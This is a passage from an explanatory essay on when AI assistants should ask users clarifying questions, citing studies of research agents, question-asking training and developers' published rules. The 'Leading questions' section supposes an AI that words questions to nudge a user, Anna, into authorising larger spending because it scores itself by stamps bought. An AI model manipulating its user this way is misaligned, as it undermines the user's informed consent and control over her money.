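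*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The table shows how the agents responded to one set of questions after the researchers removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
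| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Across three sets of questions, the reports' scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 26% to 65%. The citations were no less accurate, so a reader could easily trust a well-sourced report that answered a different question. One original question was about using a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report dealt mostly with bleeding from the lungs.

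Stating an assumption didn't protect the user either. For three of the four kinds of omission, reports in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which it didn't notice the omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which is also when a guess is least likely to be right.

Models can learn to ask better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users who each had a detailed picture in mind but described only part of it. With the same number of questions, the model recovered 78% of the missing details, up from 28% before training. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guesses.

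They then had 76 people describe photographs for an image generator and answer the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, took 440 seconds instead of 534, and got closer matches, though each question was about 21 words longer. They could look at the photograph throughout, whereas Anna has nothing like that to consult for her order and may not know what she wants until she sees the prices.

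Asking seems to help most where an agent's actions change something. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), the best method of asking raised success from 53% to 58% in a simulated web shop, where the agent had to find the right product. It raised success from 50% to 72% in simulated customer service for a retailer, where the agent could alter orders.

### Leading questions and careless answers

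An AI can word a question to make a particular answer more likely. Suppose Anna would say yes 40% of the time if asked "You said as many as possible, so shall I use your whole balance?", but would give permission to spend everything 10% of the time if asked "Shall I spend about £60, or everything in your account?" An AI that scores itself by the number of stamps will choose the first wording. Arbital lists this among the standard problems with having an AI consult its user. A similar problem arises if an AI chooses its explanations by how well people receive them.

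Even a neutral question may change what someone wants. If the AI asks Anna whether she prefers Swiss or British stamps, she may start to think about Swiss ones for the first time. Zhang and colleagues designed their simulated users to sometimes change their minds when a question touched on a subject, without fully disclosing the change. This doesn't show how often real people do the same. But an assistant that relies on questions should choose them for their value to Anna and be prepared for her answer to differ from what she would have said an hour earlier.

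Reliable assistants create a different problem, because people stop checking them. If the AI shows Anna one order a week and 99% of its orders are right, there is a 59% chance she will see no mistakes in the first year. By then she may be approving orders without reading them. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

Careless answers can make asking worse than not asking. Suppose that in the first example Anna answers wrongly 1% of the time. There is an 84% chance that she wants the usual £60, and if she does, a careless "spend it all" leads to a loss of 5,000. An AI that simply obeys her answer therefore has an expected loss of 0.84 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 42, plus 2 for the question, which makes 44. Spending £60 without asking has an expected loss of 8.

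The AI can avoid this by treating her answer as evidence rather than proof. One "spend it all" raises the probability that she means it from 16% to 95%, which is still below the 99% that the AI needs before it spends everything. If she confirms it, and the second answer is independent of the first, the probability rises to about 99.95%. Two quick clicks on the same button aren't independent, so the AI would do better to have her type the amount. It should also ask only about purchases that are hard to undo, so that she gets few enough questions to read each one.

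### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Developers also write rules on interpretation and asking. Like Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, is meant to keep models from reading instructions too literally or too liberally. Under the versions published in 2025, models should respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and address what the user implies without overstepping. Both documents also include advice to mention extra bugs without necessarily fixing them.

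Both companies also rank the people whose instructions count. Claude generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build products with it, then to users. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then developers, then users. Under both companies' rules, the text of an email, a file or a web page has no authority of its own. But OpenAI's rules let a user give such a text authority, as Ben arguably does when he forwards Anna's email with "please deal with this". The stamps go to Anna under either company's rules.

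The two companies differ a little more on when to ask. Anthropic wants Claude to ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting wastes time, Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. The best time to pause is just before a destructive action. OpenAI puts more weight on making a safe guess and stating the assumptions behind it, with questions where appropriate. It also tells agents to be cautious about irreversible harm when the user's goals are unclear.

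Stating an assumption is a weak safeguard if the results for research agents apply to other work, and it comes too late if the AI has already paid. Neither company can specify how much a question would inconvenience Anna or how much a mistake would harm her, so the model has to estimate both. She can reduce this guesswork with a standing instruction, such as to ask before spending more than £100 in a month.
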